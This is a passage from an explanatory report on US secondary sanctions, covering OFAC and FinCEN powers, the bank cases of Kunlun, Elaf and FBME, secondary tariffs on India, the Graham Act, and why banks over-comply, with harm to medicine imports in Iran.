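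**Full blocking.** OFAC can put the foreign bank on the SDN List. The resulting freeze extends to any company at least half owned by the bank. If the bank's entry carries the secondary sanctions warning, other foreigners may also risk penalties for serving it. *OFAC Iran FAQ 211* treats that warning as not applying to a bank that appears only on the CAPTA List, so a third bank would not endanger its own accounts just by dealing with such a bank.

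OFAC need not apply these penalties in order. Under the Russia order, it can freeze a bank's assets without first restricting its accounts. According to the commentary in *OFAC Iran FAQ 207*, OFAC had used correspondent-account sanctions of this type on only two banks up to December 2020, and it cut both off completely. In other cases it tended to freeze a bank's assets for conduct that might have justified the lesser penalty. The milder conditions were in the regulations for a decade without OFAC imposing them on anyone, so there is little evidence on whether partial restrictions would change a bank's behaviour.

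Tariffs and import bans, which work through trade, form a separate set of penalties.

### Anti-money-laundering powers

FinCEN's power under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which it proposed to use against Banque Misr's Emirati branches, is separate from sanctions law. FinCEN needs "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a foreign bank, or a whole country, is of primary money laundering concern. The bank need not have served anyone on a sanctions list, though many have. FinCEN's *Finding That the Islamic Republic of Iran Is a Jurisdiction* (2011) applied the standard to Iran. In 2017 FinCEN used section 311 against Bank of Dandong, a Chinese bank that it described as a conduit for North Korean money. The FAQ 207 commentator thinks that OFAC would almost certainly have sanctioned the bank if FinCEN had not acted.

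Section 311 gives FinCEN five "special measures". The first four mainly require American banks to keep records and collect information. The fifth lets FinCEN ban correspondent accounts or set conditions on them, which has much the same effect as putting a bank on the CAPTA List.

The procedure is more open than OFAC's. FinCEN's (2014) finding against FBME Bank, a Tanzanian bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, took effect immediately, but FinCEN gave the public 60 days to comment on the proposed ban. The delay gives a bank little protection, as the run on Banco Delta Asia showed.

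Congress has since given FinCEN two faster powers. A 2021 law covers money laundering connected with Russia, and a 2024 law covers trafficking in fentanyl and other opioids. Under either law, FinCEN can act against a foreign financial firm without a public comment period, including by forbidding American institutions to send it money or receive money from it. FinCEN first used the Russia power in January 2023, against Bitzlato, a cryptocurrency exchange registered in Hong Kong. It first used the opioid power in June 2025, against two Mexican banks and a brokerage. These powers depend on the type of crime suspected, so they cannot replace secondary sanctions on ordinary trade.

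### From evidence to removal

OFAC usually makes these decisions for the Treasury. It must consult the State Department on the Iran penalties. Under the Russia order, it must also consult the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, if the case rests on dealings with the wider military-industrial base. Investigators may use bank records, information from other governments and classified intelligence. OFAC does not have to prove its case to a judge before it acts.

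The US government does not have to give formal notice before it imposes a penalty. The Russia order states that a warning would make the measures "ineffectual", because a bank could move its money instantly. The government does give private warnings, but as a matter of policy, and a bank has no right to one.

OFAC softens some measures by issuing licences, which permit dealings that would otherwise be unlawful. A general licence covers everyone who meets its terms, and a specific licence covers one applicant. According to Akin Gump, OFAC accompanied the Russia order with a general licence giving American banks ten days to close the accounts of a bank on the CAPTA List, but issued no equivalent for a bank whose assets it froze. Foreign companies sometimes get time to withdraw too. OFAC's *Iran-related Designation Updates; Issuance of Iran-related General License* records that when the United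 States extended its sanctions to Iran's whole financial sector in October 2020, foreigners had 45 days to wind down business that the change made risky.

Fines, unlike these penalties, require a breach of US law. Citibank would break the law if it kept the Istanbul bank's account open after OFAC had ordered its closure. The Istanbul bank would also break the law if it deceived Citibank into keeping the account open, because causing a violation is itself an offence. In July 2026 the maximum civil fine was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful breach could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

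A company facing a civil fine has more procedural protection than a bank about to lose its accounts. OFAC first sends a notice of the proposed fine, and the company has 30 days to respond. If OFAC then imposes the fine, the regulations expressly provide for review in federal court.

A listed bank can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the listing was mistaken or that circumstances have changed. It can also propose remedies, such as closing accounts or replacing managers. OFAC sets no fixed term for a listing.

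The bank can also sue, but American judges give the government wide latitude on national security. They generally ask whether the agency followed the law and had a reasonable basis for its decision, rather than deciding the case afresh. The government may also show the judge classified evidence that the bank never sees.

FBME's lawsuit delayed a section 311 ban by more than a year and a half, but Cypriot authorities had already taken control of the bank's main branch within days of FinCEN's original finding in 2014. In August 2015 a federal judge in Washington suspended the ban, concluding that FinCEN had probably failed to disclose enough unclassified evidence and to consider milder measures properly. FinCEN repeated the procedure and issued a new rule, which the court upheld in April 2017.

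### Bank of Kunlun and Elaf Islamic Bank

On 31 July 2012 the Treasury closed the US banking system to Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. According to Export Law Blog's *OFAC Drops CISADA Bomb on Two Banks* (2012), this was the first use of the account sanctions in the 2010 Iran law.

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Kunlun Bank in China and Elaf Bank in Iraq* (2012) accused both banks of knowingly carrying out significant transactions for listed Iranian banks, which was the legal ground for penalising them. Officials alleged that Kunlun had provided services worth hundreds of millions of dollars to more than six such banks. Elaf's case concerned one, the Export Development Bank of Iran. Export Law Blog complained that OFAC's notice gave almost no detail beyond the regulation it had applied. American banks had ten days to close any accounts they held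 for either bank.

RFE/RL reported the Treasury as saying that Elaf had "immediately" approached American officials and frozen the Export Development Bank's accounts. Elaf also reduced its exposure to the rest of Iran's financial system, according to Arab News' *US removes Iraqi bank from Iran sanctions list* (2013). The Treasury lifted the ban on 17 May 2013, less than ten months after imposing it.

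Kunlun was still on the CAPTA List in March 2026, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, and OFAC had never moved it to the SDN List. It kept handling trade between China and Iran, and for years was the main Chinese bank to do so.

The penalty harmed Kunlun much less than Elaf. The FAQ 207 commentator states that Kunlun had never had a US correspondent account, so there was none to close. Adam Szubin, who ran OFAC at the time, later described Kunlun as "a tiny regional bank" with almost no dollar business. Its majority owner was China National Petroleum Corporation, a state oil company with its own interest in Iranian oil. Elaf was a private bank with only one Iranian relationship to give up. The two banks differed in too many ways to show how often account closures work, but each one's response was consistent with what it stood to lose.

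In late 2018, as the suspended American sanctions on Iran returned, even Kunlun told customers that it would limit its Iranian business to humanitarian goods and other trade outside the sanctioned sectors. It had no US account left to lose, but OFAC could still have frozen its assets, and its parent company had business around the world.

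## How does access to the American market add to the pressure?

Bank of Kunlun had no US accounts to lose, but many companies that can manage without American banks still sell goods in the United States, buy American equipment or send their executives there. The US government can cut a single company off from part of the American market. It can also impose a secondary tariff, which raises the duty on all goods a country sells to the United States.

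### The menu in the Iran Sanctions Act

The Iran Sanctions Act gives the president a list of penalties to choose from. Congress raised the minimum from two of six in 1996 to three of nine in 2010 and five of twelve in 2012. Besides restricting a company's payments and property, he can:

- refuse support from the Export-Import Bank, the US export credit agency, for American sales to the company;
- refuse licences to export controlled American goods and technology to it;
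- forbid US financial institutions to lend it more than $10 million in a year;
- bar it from federal contracts;
- ban or restrict imports from it;
- forbid Americans to invest in its shares or bonds;
- refuse visas to its executives and controlling shareholders.

An import ban would not hurt a refinery that sells only in Asia, but it could ruin a carmaker with a network of American dealers. The president can also choose penalties that do little harm. When the State Department penalised Venezuela's state oil company in 2011 for supplying fuel to Iran, it barred the company from federal contracts, Export-Import Bank support and US export licences. It did not stop the company from selling oil to the United States, then its largest customer. A ban on those sales would have hurt the company far more, but it would also have deprived American refineries of crude.

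### Turkey's Russian missiles

The 2017 sanctions act requires the president to punish buyers of Russian weapons with at least five penalties from a similar list of twelve.

Turkey, a NATO member, agreed in 2017 to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system, for a reported $2.5 billion. The first parts arrived in July 2019. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme that month, under a separate decision, but did not impose sanctions under the 2017 act until December 2020.

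The penalties applied to the Presidency of Defence Industries, the Turkish agency that buys weapons. The State Department stopped new US export licences for the agency, capped its loans from American institutions at $10 million a year and ended Export-Import Bank support for sales to it. The United States also committed to opposing loans to the agency from international lenders. It froze the US assets of the agency's head and three other officials and restricted their visas. The measures did not cover Turkey's armed forces, its other companies or its exports to the United States.

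Turkey still had the missiles in 2025. The penalties came too late to prevent the purchase, and giving up the system would have meant losing the money it had spent. The penalties may have done more to deter other buyers, but the United States applied the act unevenly. It penalised a Chinese military procurement agency in 2018 for buying Russian fighters and S-400 equipment, but did not penalise India, which began receiving S-400s in 2021.

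### Who pays a secondary tariff?

Unlike a penalty on the Turkish toolmaker for its sale to Iran, a secondary tariff on Turkey would also hit a Turkish towel maker that had never dealt with Iran.

The American importer would pay the duty, not the towel maker. If a retailer imports $100,000 of the towels under a 25 percent secondary tariff, it pays $25,000 to US customs. It can absorb that cost or charge its customers more, which hurts Americans. It can also demand a lower price from the towel maker or buy from another country, which hurts Turkey.

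A tariff can put pressure on a country whose oil buyers have no American business. The country also cannot shield itself by sending all its sanctioned trade through one expendable bank, as China did for years with Bank of Kunlun. But the incentive for each refinery is indirect. If one gives up sanctioned oil, it loses its discount, and exporters such as towel makers still face the duty unless the government persuades the other refineries to stop as well.

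### Venezuela and India

President Trump introduced this type of tariff in an order of 24 March 2025. From 2 April, the Secretary of State could impose a 25 percent duty on all goods from any country that imported Venezuelan oil, directly or through intermediaries. The duty would expire a year after the country's last purchase, or earlier if officials agreed. The administration never imposed the duty on any country, but the announcement led some buyers, including India's Reliance Industries, to pause purchases.

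India was the first country to face a secondary tariff. In August 2025 Trump added a 25 percent duty on Indian goods because of India's purchases of Russian oil. This doubled the total duty to 50 percent, although medicines, smartphones and some other goods were exempt. China bought more Russian oil than India but faced no such duty. It was better able to retaliate, and Washington was trying to preserve a truce in its trade war with China.

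Indian refineries kept buying Russian crude after the duty was imposed. Tanker-tracking estimates put their imports at roughly 1.6 to 1.8 million barrels a day in the autumn of 2025, close to the level before the duty. Imports fell to about 1.2 million in December, after OFAC put Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, on the SDN List in October. The timing suggests that the sanctions on the sellers mattered more than the duty, but India was also negotiating to have the duty removed, so the two effects are hard to separate.

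Washington removed the additional duty in February 2026. India had committed to stop importing Russian oil, according to BillTrack50's summary of the order, *Modifying Duties To Address Threats to the United States*. The change was part of a trade framework that also cut the other duty from 25 to 18 percent, as reported in IANS's *Trump waives Russia oil tariffs under Graham Act, bringing relief to India* (2026). The tariff may have helped Washington obtain India's commitment, but it did not end the trade, as IANS still described India in October as one of the largest buyers of Russian crude.

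### A duty set against an oil discount

This example uses invented figures for a country roughly in India's position. The country exports $80 billion of goods a year to the United States. It imports 5 million barrels of oil a day, including 1.5 million from a sanctioned seller at a discount of $5 a barrel. The United States threatens to put a 25 percent duty on the country's exports unless the country stops buying the sanctioned oil.

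The discount on the oil saves the country about $2.7 billion a year. A 25% tariff on its $80 billion of exports to the United States would come to $20 billion if trade stayed the same, but American importers would pay that. The country's own loss would depend on how many orders it lost and how far its companies cut their prices, so comparing $20 billion with $2.7 billion doesn't show whether it should give up the oil.

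Suppose American customers cancel 30 percent of their orders, or $24 billion. The country can redirect some of its workers and materials to other uses, so its lasting loss is perhaps a fifth of that sum. Its exporters also cut their prices by 5 percent on the remaining $56 billion.

Giving up the sanctioned oil has a second cost. The country would have to compete for other crude, which might raise the world price. The table includes an assumed increase of $2 a barrel on all the oil the country imports.

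| Choice | Source of the loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Keep buying | Cancelled orders | $4.8 billion |
| | Price cuts | $2.8 billion |
| | **Total** | **$7.6 billion** |
| Stop buying | Lost discount | $2.7 billion |
| | Higher world oil price | $3.7 billion |
| | **Total** | **$6.4 billion** |

On these assumptions, the country is still slightly better off if it stops buying. It would do better to continue if the discount were above about $7 a barrel, or if half of its exports were exempt from the duty, which would reduce the cost of continuing to $3.8 billion.

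The refineries get the discount, while companies such as the towel maker bear the loss, so the government's choice may depend on which group has more influence. Americans would also pay $10.5 billion more for the $56 billion of goods they still buy, even after the price cuts, although the US Treasury would collect $13.3 billion in duty.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

The Venezuelan and Indian duties rested on IEEPA, the emergency law behind most sanctions programmes. An order of February 2026, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), rested on the same law and allowed tariffs on any country that bought goods or services from Iran.

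On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The case concerned tariffs Trump had imposed over drug trafficking and trade deficits, but the ruling applies to any tariff imposed under the act. The act lets a president "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this included taxing them. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, which delegates its tariff powers to presidents explicitly and with limits.

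Three of the six justices in the majority, including Roberts, also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic and political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

The government had also argued that IEEPA must allow tariffs because it allows the harsher step of banning imports. The Court rejected this, reasoning that the power to impose tariffs is different in kind because it raises revenue from domestic importers. A president can therefore still use IEEPA to ban imports, freeze assets or close a foreign bank's accounts, but cannot use it to charge even a 1 percent duty.

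Trump then ended the IEEPA duties. The orders he cancelled included those on Venezuelan oil and on India, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The duty on India had ended two weeks before the ruling, so India had made its promise in return for the removal of a tariff that the Court would soon have struck down.

Other tariff laws remain, but they fit secondary tariffs poorly. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) describes the ones the administration has used. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law covers particular products, such as steel and cars. Section 301 of a 1974 law covers unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden American commerce. A burden from India's purchases of Russian oil would be hard to show, but the administration has read the section broadly. In July 2026 it used section 301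 to impose a 10 percent duty on certain European goods after an investigation into forced-labour rules. States and other plaintiffs have challenged some of these tariffs in court.

### The Graham Act

Congress provided a more explicit legal basis for such tariffs in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. Senator Graham's original bill would have required a tariff of at least 500 percent on imports from any country that continued to buy Russian oil, gas, petroleum products or uranium, according to Aris (2026), in *Graham's "hellish" Russian sanctions bill moving forward*. The version negotiated with the White House in mid-2026 capped the tariff at 100 percent and limited the number of countries it could apply to.

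Under that version, a country faces the tariff if it was among the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or natural gas over the previous year and knowingly makes new purchases at least 30 days after the law takes effect. The five countries that do most to help Russia evade oil sanctions face it too. Gas buyers can avoid the tariff if they bought less than 15 percent of Russia's gas exports and have taken "significant steps" to buy less. The US Trade Representative must revise the list of top importers every 180 days and can raise or lower a country's rate according to its purchases.

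Many of these terms are vague, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out before the law passed. It is unclear whether a private refinery's purchase counts as a purchase by its "country", or whether the European Union could count as one country. The law also does not explain how to rank the countries that help with evasion. The president would probably have wide discretion on these points, because courts review his tariff decisions less strictly than those of the Trade Representative.

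The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supported the bill, arguing that its criteria were specific and emphasising a clause that confined the tariffs to Russia and the countries that met those criteria. But Hillman and Harrell (2026), in *The Russia Sanctions Bill*, counted up to 15 countries that might qualify, depending on how one reads the lists and how much they overlap. They objected that duties on clothing, food and medicines have little to do with Russia and that Americans would pay them. Three House Democrats complained that the bill widened the president's tariff powers without requiring him to sanction Russia (Xinhua, *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law*, 2026).

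The day after the House vote, China also objected to the threat as interference beyond American jurisdiction, according to a September 2026 report in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. A duty on goods entering the United States ordinarily falls within American jurisdiction, but the threatened duty is meant to change what China buys from Russia.

The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 11 on 7 August, after rejecting an amendment to remove the tariffs. The White House had opposed the amendment, and the Office of Management and Budget called the tariff powers "crucial" to ending the war in Ukraine. The House passed it on 16 September by 262 votes to 159 (Santaliz, 2026, *House passes Russia sanctions bill*), and Trump signed the act two days later.

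The law lets the president terminate or waive a country's tariff. To terminate it, he must certify that the country has stopped the conduct and given reliable assurances for the future. Congress then has 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the termination. To waive the tariff, he only has to certify that a waiver is in the national interest and send Congress a report explaining why.

Trump used the waiver on 16 October, two days before the deadline for imposing the tariffs. According to IANS, his order imposed duties of 100 percent on the top importers and evasion centres and 500 percent on Russia, but a later section suspended them all. The order did not say which countries were the top importers or evasion centres. It also waived most of the act's sanctions on foreigners but left earlier sanctions on Russia in force.

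Singh and Ward (2026), in *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*, point to the approaching midterm elections and to analysts' warnings that the measures could raise oil prices, which the war with Iran had already driven up. Trump had also been growing friendlier towards Moscow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, said the waivers had "nothing to do with our national security" (Kulkarni, 2026, *Trump waives tariffs on Russian oil buyers*).

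Two members of Congress, one from each party, had asked Trump to make any waiver temporary and to tie it to measurable cuts in support for Russia's war. His waivers have no such condition and last until the president or the Secretary of State decides otherwise. Meanwhile, the Trade Representative monitors purchases of Russian oil and gas. India and China therefore still face a possible 100 percent duty, but they do not know how much Russian oil they would have to give up to avoid it.

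## Why do foreign banks and firms comply, often beyond what is asked?

When a bank or company decides whether to comply, the same owners take both the gain and the loss, so its choice is usually simpler than that of India's government, which had to weigh its refineries' profits against its exporters' sales. For most international banks, business with a sanctioned country is worth so little compared with their American business that even a small risk of a penalty outweighs it. Many also refuse lawful trade that is closely related to something sanctioned, which is known as over-compliance.

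### When does it pay to obey?

Let G be the profit a bank makes each year from sanctioned trade, L the yearly profit it would lose if the United States penalised it, and p the chance of a penalty. The bank's expected loss is p × L, so it should drop the trade if:

p × L > G

Suppose a large bank earns $200 million a year from business that depends on its US accounts and $2 million from trade with Iran (these figures are invented). It should leave Iran if it puts the chance of losing those accounts above 1 percent, because 1 percent of $200 million is $2 million. A small bank that also earns $2 million from Iran, but only $500,000 from business that depends on its US accounts, should keep the Iranian trade even if it is certain to lose the accounts.

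Zoffer argues that no bank will put one client, or even all its clients in a country, above access to dollar clearing. That is true of the large bank in this example but not the small one.

Economists call this kind of condition a "participation constraint". Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) explain in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that a target gives in only if obeying leaves it better off than refusing, and that the difference limits how much a powerful state can demand. If the large bank puts the chance of a penalty at 5 percent, its expected loss is $10 million. It would therefore give up the Iranian trade and, if Washington asked, up to $8 million of other business.

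The formula is a simplification. Directors may fear the ruin of their bank more than an average loss suggests, and customers may leave before any penalty takes effect, as they did at Banco Delta Asia. A state-owned bank may be under government orders to continue the trade.

### Why the largest banks are hard to punish

A bank's estimate of p depends on whether it expects Washington to carry out the threat. A threat is believable only if carrying it out would harm the United States less than backing down. If Washington backed down, other banks would take its later threats less seriously.

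Cutting off a small foreign bank does almost no harm to the United States. But a bank with trillions of dollars in assets handles payments for American exporters, borrows from American banks and trades with them every day. If it suddenly lost its dollar accounts, a financial crisis could follow, and its home government might retaliate. The next table adds a giant bank to the example, again with invented figures.

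| | Small bank | Large bank | Giant bank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yearly loss from a penalty (L) | $0.5 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Yearly gain from sanctioned trade (G) | $2 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a penalty, as the bank sees it (p) | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $0.1 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Better choice | Keep trading | Stop | Keep trading |

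Giant banks have the most to lose, but they keep dealing with sanctioned parties because they doubt that Washington would act against them. The foreign banks that the United States has cut off for serving its targets, such as Bank of Kunlun, have mostly been small, and in 2026 it still had not cut off China's largest banks.

The giant bank should stop if its estimate of p rises even slightly, from 0.2 percent to just over 0.5 percent. Washington could also threaten a milder penalty, such as a ban on trade finance. This would hurt the bank less, but the bank might find the threat easier to believe because carrying it out would also do less harm to the United States.

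### Threats that work leave few traces

A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore concludes that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. Governments will then impose sanctions mostly on targets that have already decided to hold out, so a study that counts only imposed sanctions will understate how often coercion works. On this view, the Treasury's claim that most of the 120 banks it briefed changed their practices matters more than Bank of Kunlun's defiance.

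Later statistical work supports part of Drezner's argument. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of foreign aid and sanctions threats, cites a 2013 finding by Bapat and colleagues that threats of severe costs were far more effective than others. But governments may make threats mainly where they expect to succeed. The argument is also hard to test on banks. A bank that closes an Iranian account seldom explains why, and it might have closed the account anyway for being unprofitable.

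Drezner was writing about governments rather than banks. An earlier model, in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998), assumes that both sides think about future disputes as well as the immediate cost. A government that expects many more quarrels with Washington may fear that giving in will invite further demands. A private bank in Frankfurt can ignore that problem, but a Chinese state bank may not be free to.

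### Control of financial networks

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why the United States can make such threats. Large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect". It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". In the bank's calculation, the chokepoint effect raises L, and the panopticon effect raises p because American banks' records help investigators find sanctioned payments.

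The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could obtain information from the companies at the centre of the internet but lacked the institutions to make them cut off other countries. It could do both through Swift, but only if its European allies agreed. They mention dollar clearing only briefly, as another likely example. Washington does not need its allies' agreement to use it.

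Their article challenges an older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that economic ties make countries vulnerable to each other. Keohane and Nye expected global networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided over time. The giant bank gives their view some support, because the damage its collapse would do to Americans protects it.

Other scholars accept that hubs confer power but explain its use differently. In Drezner, Farrell and Newman's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), a collection of essays on the theory, Michael Mastanduno points to the dominant state's national security fears. Clayton and colleagues emphasise substitutes, because a threat to withhold something is weak if the target can get it elsewhere, and a target that expects the threat will start to arrange alternatives. They note that sanctions on Russian oil and gas were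 less effective because China and India were large alternative buyers.

### Why banks refuse lawful trade

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a European bank would earn $2,500 by handling the payment for a shipment of insulin to Iran. The trade is lawful, but checking the buyer, its owners and its bank costs $1,000. After the checks, there is still a one in 100,000 chance that the bank has missed something, such as a sanctioned owner, and will lose $200 million, which is an expected loss of $2,000. The total cost of $3,000 exceeds the fee, so the bank refuses the payment. A very small risk of a large loss can therefore stop a lawful sale if the bank earns little from it.

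Vague terms in the rules, such as "significant" and "any service", increase the risk that remains after the checks.

Large fines increase how much a bank can lose by breaching sanctions. BNP Paribas's 2014 penalty was about eight times the $1.1 billion the bank had set aside, and the previous record was HSBC's $1.9 billion in 2012. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks then reassessed correspondent banking, which had always earned low margins and which they now also saw as high-risk.

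BNP Paribas had broken primary sanctions, so secondary sanctions are only one cause of this caution. Banks also avoid Iran because of ordinary commercial and legal risks. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, Iran has failed to adopt international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, which would make its banks unattractive partners even without sanctions.

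More precise sanctions do not necessarily reduce over-compliance. *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that American sanctions tended to block whole categories of trade with a country until George W. Bush's presidency. Banks could follow a simple rule, but now they have to separate sanctioned customers from lawful ones in the same country, which takes more work. The Sentry's *The Costs and Benefits of Economic Coercion* (2022) argues that governments overuse sanctions and should apply them more surgically. That would make more trade lawful, but a bank that cannot afford the checks may still refuse it.

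A cross-border payment also needs the consent of every bank in the chain. Each bank repeats the sanctions checks (Smets, 2025, *Cross-border payments*, a speech for the Bank for International Settlements). If four banks each independently accept 80 percent of lawful Iranian payments, only 41 percent will get through. A small bank may also hold back lawful payments for fear of losing its own correspondent account.

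### Medicine in Iran

US sanctions on Iran exempt medicine, but an importer still needs a bank, an insurer and a shipping company. *Impacts of international sanctions on Iranian pharmaceutical market* (Cheraghali, 2013) reported that restrictions on payments and insurance forced Iranian companies to pay cash in advance for medicines and raw materials. *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians' Right to Health*, a systematic review, reported that Iran made about 96 percent of its medicines by volume. But imports accounted for about 40 percent of the market's value, and domestic factories needed foreign ingredients and equipment.

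*Impact of economic sanctions on access to noncommunicable diseases medicines* (Kheirandish, Varahrami and colleagues, 2018) tracked monthly sales of 26 drugs and drug groups in Iran from 2008 to 2013. It used an interrupted time series to test whether trends changed after the sanctions on Iran's banks in 2011 and its central bank in 2012. Availability fell significantly for 13 of the 26, six of which were available only as imports. It also fell for ten others, but by amounts that could have been due to chance.

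The researchers also did not survey any other country for comparison, and some of their figures varied greatly from year to year. Average use of cytarabine, a cancer drug, fell by about four-fifths between late 2010 and late 2011, rose to a new high in 2012 and then fell by more than half. The lead author worked for Iran's drug regulator, which had a stake in the findings.

A smaller study, *The Impact of the Sanctions Made Against Iran*, surveyed 40 pharmacies in Tehran in the summers of 2012 and 2013. The share that could supply all essential asthma medicines fell from 60 to 28 percent. Availability fell by 42 percent for locally made medicines and 19 percent for imported ones, so domestic production gave patients little protection.

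Both studies show that medicines became scarcer as sanctions tightened, but neither isolates the effect of over-compliance. Sanctions also cut Iran's oil income and weakened its currency, which would have made imports harder to afford even if every bank had been willing to handle the payments.

Individual refusals are better evidence of over-compliance. When the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, its targets included a bank that had handled most payments for Iran's humanitarian imports. *Fresh sanctions on Iran are already choking off medicine imports, economists say*, in the Daily Times, reports that some European banks refused to process such payments. Iranian patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, also had trouble getting imported medicine that controls their iron levels. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, reports that the reasons given for stopping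 these exports were unclear exemptions and fear of high fines.

The shortages of 2026 are even harder to attribute to any one cause. Naharnet's *Iranians face soaring prices for medicine* (2026) reports that some medicines have more than tripled in price. But Iran is also at war, the United States is blockading its ports, and its currency has lost half its value.

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compares death rates in sanctioned countries with those in similar unsanctioned ones, using data from 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It also checks whether mortality had begun to rise before the sanctions. It estimates that unilateral sanctions by the United States and the European Union caused about 564,000 deaths a year from 2012 to 2021, with a range of roughly 368,000 to 761,000. Young children were among the worst affected.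 The paper finds no such effect for United Nations sanctions.

The study's estimate of total deaths depends on how well its statistical methods separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that often lead to them. One method predicts sanctions from how much a country's United Nations votes differ from those of the United States and Europe. This works only if these voting differences have no other connection with health, which is doubtful. The study also covers sanctions of all kinds, so it cannot show how many deaths, if any, resulted from banks refusing lawful payments.

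### Aid payments and closed accounts

Aid groups need banks to pay local staff and suppliers. *The European Union and the Sanctions Regimes against Iran* (Brockmann and Preble, 2021) lists regulatory burdens and restrictions on financial services among the obstacles to aid work in Iran. The harm is hard to measure because cancelled transfers do not appear in trade or sales figures. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association, about two-thirds of US non-profits that worked abroad reported trouble with banks, including delayed transfers and higher fees. The survey covered work in many countries, and the trouble arose partly from banks' worries about terrorist financing and money laundering.

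There is more evidence on the closure of correspondent accounts. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) uses Swift data to show that the number of active correspondent relationships fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments grew. Country pairs with a direct connection fell from 10,800 to 9,800. Most countries could still make payments through longer chains of banks, but small and poor countries were at greater risk of losing access.

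Sanctions do not appear to have been the main reason countries lost correspondent banks. Rice and von Peter compared countries and found that those with worse corruption lost more correspondents. Countries that international monitors had repeatedly called high-risk for money laundering lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than others. The number of years a country had spent under US sanctions did not have the expected effect, and some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents. The analysis was preliminary, and it could have missed the effect of a large fine that made banks more cautious everywhere.

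Borchert and colleagues asked banks in 28 economies, mostly in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, why correspondent banks had withdrawn. Of the 91 that completed the survey, 37 percent said the business no longer justified the cost of the checks, and 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement of rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3 percent blamed lower demand.

The economists then studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They compared firms in towns where at least one local bank had lost a correspondent with similar firms in towns where none had. Before the losses, exports in the two groups had followed similar trends. Afterwards, firms in the affected towns exported less and were more likely to stop exporting. Domestic sales made up for only part of the lost exports, and the firms eventually cut jobs. Kirschenmann,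 Borchert and colleagues found in a later version of the study, also called *Broken Relationships*, that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some closed.

These results measure the harm to firms when banks lose correspondents for any reason. The firms had done nothing to attract suspicion, and many could not simply switch banks. Some local banks found replacement correspondents in Russia and Austria, but these were imperfect substitutes (Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, 2021, *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe*).

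### Exemptions, licences and comfort letters

The Treasury replies that its rules already allow humanitarian trade and that banks sometimes go further than it wants. It has tried to reassure them by issuing additional general licences. In February 2020, for example, OFAC authorised certain humanitarian trade involving Iran's central bank, and in December 2022 it issued licences for aid groups under many of its sanctions programmes.

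The Treasury can also assure a bank, in a comfort letter, that it does not intend to penalise a particular transaction or arrangement. It gave such assurances for a Swiss payment channel, opened in 2020, that let Swiss companies sell food and medicine to Iran. The companies had to give the authorities detailed information about their customers and deals. A trial payment that January, for about €2.3 million of cancer and transplant medicines, showed that the method could work. It did not show that the channel could support a country's medical imports.

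Human Rights Watch (2019) found that broad sanctions on Iranian banks and aggressive statements by American officials had drastically constrained humanitarian imports despite the exemptions. Sanction Law (2025), a legal blog, reports that most American banks do not want to process payments related to Iran even if the customer has an OFAC licence. It also blames European rules that left banks to apply for authorisation.

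In the insulin example, a licence would reduce the bank's legal risk, but the bank would still earn only $2,500 and have to check the buyer. It might also have to keep more records to prove the sale met the licence's terms. If the licence halved the remaining risk, the expected loss would fall to $1,000 and the bank would make a profit of $500. But if the extra records cost more than $500, it would still refuse. A comfort letter to that bank would not bind the other banks in the chain, and any of them could still stop the payment.

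## How well have secondary sanctions worked against Iran and Russia?

Washington wants secondary sanctions to make foreign banks and other firms stop dealing with the target, so that the target loses income and changes its policy. Two US campaigns led foreign customers to give up most of their purchases of Iranian oil, costing Iran tens of billions of dollars a year, but only the first ended in an agreement. The threat to sanction banks that served Russia disrupted trade for several months but had no visible effect on the war in Ukraine.

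### Iran's oil exports since 2011

Oil exports are the most useful single measure for Iran, because they reflect both what foreign buyers did and how much Iran could earn. The figures below are approximate because tankers carrying Iranian oil often switch off their transponders, and tracking firms' estimates can differ by several hundred thousand barrels a day.

| Period | Exports (million barrels a day) | Conditions |
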